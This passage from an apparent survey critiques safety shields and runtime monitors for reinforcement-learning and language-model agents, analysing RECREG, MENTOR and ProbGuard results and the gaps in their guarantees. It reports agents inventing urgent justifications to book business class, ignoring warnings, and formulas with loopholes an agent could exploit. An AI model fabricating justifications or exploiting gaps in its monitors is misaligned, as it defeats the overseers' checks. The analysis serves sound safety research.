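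RECREG's safety theorem would not cover these experiments even if calibration were perfect, because it requires the step limits to add up to at most the overall risk limit. Each step limit was 1%, so over the maximum episode length they add up to 270 in Seaquest and 10 in the other benchmark, Safety Gym.

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot uses a camera to find goals while avoiding hazards. One baseline, approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), is an earlier method that also checks imagined runs but keeps following the task policy in them. Another adds a Lagrangian penalty to DreamerV3. Each cell gives the average return and the violation rate over five random seeds.

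| Task | DreamerV3, no constraint | DreamerV3 with Lagrangian | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest, surfacing rule | 2,440, 0.053% | 706, 0.098% | 2,350, 0.042% | 3,140, 0.044% |
| Seaquest, deadline rule | 2,440, 0.179% | 580, 0.019% | 2,480, 0.020% | 2,700, 0.025% |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal1 | 22.2, 5.6% | 19.1, 1.1% | 16.7, 0.38% | 17.3, 0.50% |
| Safety Gym, PointGoal2 | 20.6, 18.8% | 12.7, 3.4% | 6.4, 1.3% | 7.9, 2.1% |
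| Safety Gym, CarGoal1 | 17.4, 8.4% | 11.2, 4.4% | 7.3, 0.55% | 7.6, 0.37% |

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which do not use a world model, did much worse in Seaquest, with returns of 80 to 543 and violation rates of 0.17% to 0.26%.

These rates are almost certainly per step. A game of Seaquest normally ends when the submarine loses its last life, and it loses a life when it is hit or runs out of oxygen. The surfacing requirement forbids both, so nearly every finished game violates it, and 0.044% cannot be the share of games with a violation. As a per-step rate, 0.044% means about one violation every 2,250 steps. If violations were spread evenly, about 36% of 1,000-step runs would contain at least one. The experiments therefore show that RECREG makes violations rarer, but not that it keeps the probability of a violation during a run below a small limit.

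RECREG lowered the violation rate by 86% for the deadline rule but by only 16% for the surfacing rule, which good play mostly satisfies anyway. It had the highest return in both Seaquest tasks, but its lead over AMBS was 1.7 standard errors for the surfacing rule and less than half a standard error for the deadline rule, so neither result is conclusive. Goodall and Belardinelli call the two methods almost inseparable in Safety Gym. Both had far fewer violations there than the unconstrained agent, but got only about a third of its return in PointGoal2.

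A designer who does not trust the world model can test the finished policy directly. Supporting a 1% limit takes 299 episodes without a violation, or about eight million steps if each Seaquest episode runs to its maximum length. A simulator can easily run that many, but the policies would fail the test with violation rates like these.

### Language-model agents

Researchers have begun to apply the same tools to agents that use a language model to choose actions, such as calling a booking system or controlling a household robot. Labelling is difficult here because so much of the run is text. In *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026) give the example of a rule that an agent must greet customers warmly, which can't be checked without judging whether a greeting was warm. They use a language model to label individual events and a temporal logic monitor to check their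 order. Even small labelling models used this way detected violations at least as well as the strongest language models judging whole transcripts. Language models became less accurate at this kind of temporal reasoning as events moved further apart and as the number of rules grew.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi et al., 2026) uses such labels to block actions. A language model translates a company manual into temporal logic formulas and rules about the arguments of tool calls. One formula forbids booking a trip before checking the distance. The shield tracks each route separately, so a distance check for Toronto–Chicago does not permit a booking for Toronto–Montreal. When the shield blocks a call, it also suggests a permitted one, because agents that receive only a refusal often repeat the blocked call.

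Anand and colleagues measured the share of tasks that an agent completed correctly in all five attempts. On a set of banking tasks, the shield raised this share from 33% to 80% for the open-weight model Gemma 4. Two commercial models gained between 3 and 27 percentage points on four other sets of tasks. On the retail tasks, GPT-5.4 mini improved from 21% to 40%. These figures are not violation probabilities, because an attempt also fails if the agent never finishes the task.

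MENTOR's checks are deterministic once the labels are fixed, but a language model supplies some of the labels. If it mislabels 1% of events, the union bound on the probability of at least one wrong label in a 20-event task is 20%. The source of the labels also matters, because agents without a shield often invented an urgent reason to book business class. MENTOR extracts the urgency from the user's request before the agent acts, so inventing a reason does not help.

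*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that an agent will stay safe. It describes each situation by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It counts how often one combination of facts follows another in logged runs, and uses these counts to build a Markov chain of the agent's behaviour. For rules with deadlines, it combines this chain with an automaton. The model checker PRISM then computes the probability of staying safe from the current state. If that probability is below a threshold, ProbGuard either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

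They tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini:

| Response | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

If the chain were exact and halting were safe, a threshold of 0.9 would keep the violation probability at or below 10%. Risks could not add up as they do under a delta-shield, because the chain already includes the agent's likely later actions. Warning the agent gives no such guarantee, because the agent may ignore the warning and, once warned, no longer behaves as it did in the logs. With warnings, 14.1% of runs were unsafe.

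The chain was also far from exact. Wang and colleagues used 30 logged runs per task, but their method would need between 530 and 100,000 to estimate the probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. They also add one imaginary observation of each permitted transition, so that a transition missing from the logs does not count as impossible. If a state appears 10 times in the logs and has four permitted successors, each successor gets a probability of at least 1/14, about 7%, even if it never followed that state in the logs. With so little data, this correction can affect the estimate as much as the agent's real behaviour does.

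The Markov assumption is doubtful too. A language model chooses its next action based on the whole conversation, but the chain's probabilities depend only on the current facts. Suppose that, with the stove on, the agent leaves the kitchen with probability 80% if the user has just asked for a parcel and 5% otherwise. If one in five logged runs contains such a request, the chain uses 20% for all of them and greatly understates the danger when there is a request. More logs would not correct this, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their error bounds do not cover it. Adding "request pending" to the facts would solve this case. Using the whole conversation as the state would make the assumption always hold, but almost no state would occur twice, so the logs would contain too little data to estimate the transition probabilities.

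### Harms that the requirement leaves out

Even with perfect labels and an exact model, the guarantee covers only what the formula forbids. Some errors are simple slips. In one of the colour bomb tasks from the RECREG experiments, an agent that enters a bomb square has to stay there for one more step. The printed formula is

$$(\neg B \wedge X B) \rightarrow X B,$$

which is true for every trace, because its conclusion is already part of its condition. The conclusion should be $XXB$, with a G in front of the whole formula. The printed medic rule accepts an agent that touches a bomb and never visits a medic. For PointGoal2, the printed formula forbids only being in a hazard and touching a vase at the same time. The experiments probably used the intended rules, since the automata for the two colour bomb rules have 4 and 22 states, while a formula that is always true needs only one. But a designer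 who copied the formulas would get a high probability of satisfying the wrong requirement.

Other formulas match the rule the designer intended but still leave a loophole. One rule that Wang and colleagues use is that the agent must not be out of the kitchen for more than 10 minutes while the stove is on. An agent could step back in for a moment every nine minutes and never break the rule, even if the pot boiled dry. The Seaquest deadline rule applies only once a diver is aboard, so a submarine that leaves every diver in the water satisfies it with probability 1, although the reward for rescuing divers discourages this.

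The labels may also leave out details that matter. Anand and colleagues found that the evaluator of SOP-Bench, a benchmark for agents that follow company procedures, ignores the arguments of tool calls, so it accepts some runs in which the agent calls the right tool with the wrong values. MENTOR checks the arguments but not what the agent writes to people, so an agent could follow every booking rule and still give a customer false information.

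To catch mistakes in translating the manual into formulas, Anand and colleagues have a language model write example traces and mark each one as compliant or not. A program then checks whether the formulas classify the traces the same way, and any disagreement leads to a revision. This would catch a formula that accepts everything, as long as the examples include a violation, but it cannot catch a harm that the manual never mentions. It could also miss a misreading of the manual, because they used Claude Opus 5 both to write the formulas and to mark the examples, and the same misreading could appear in both.
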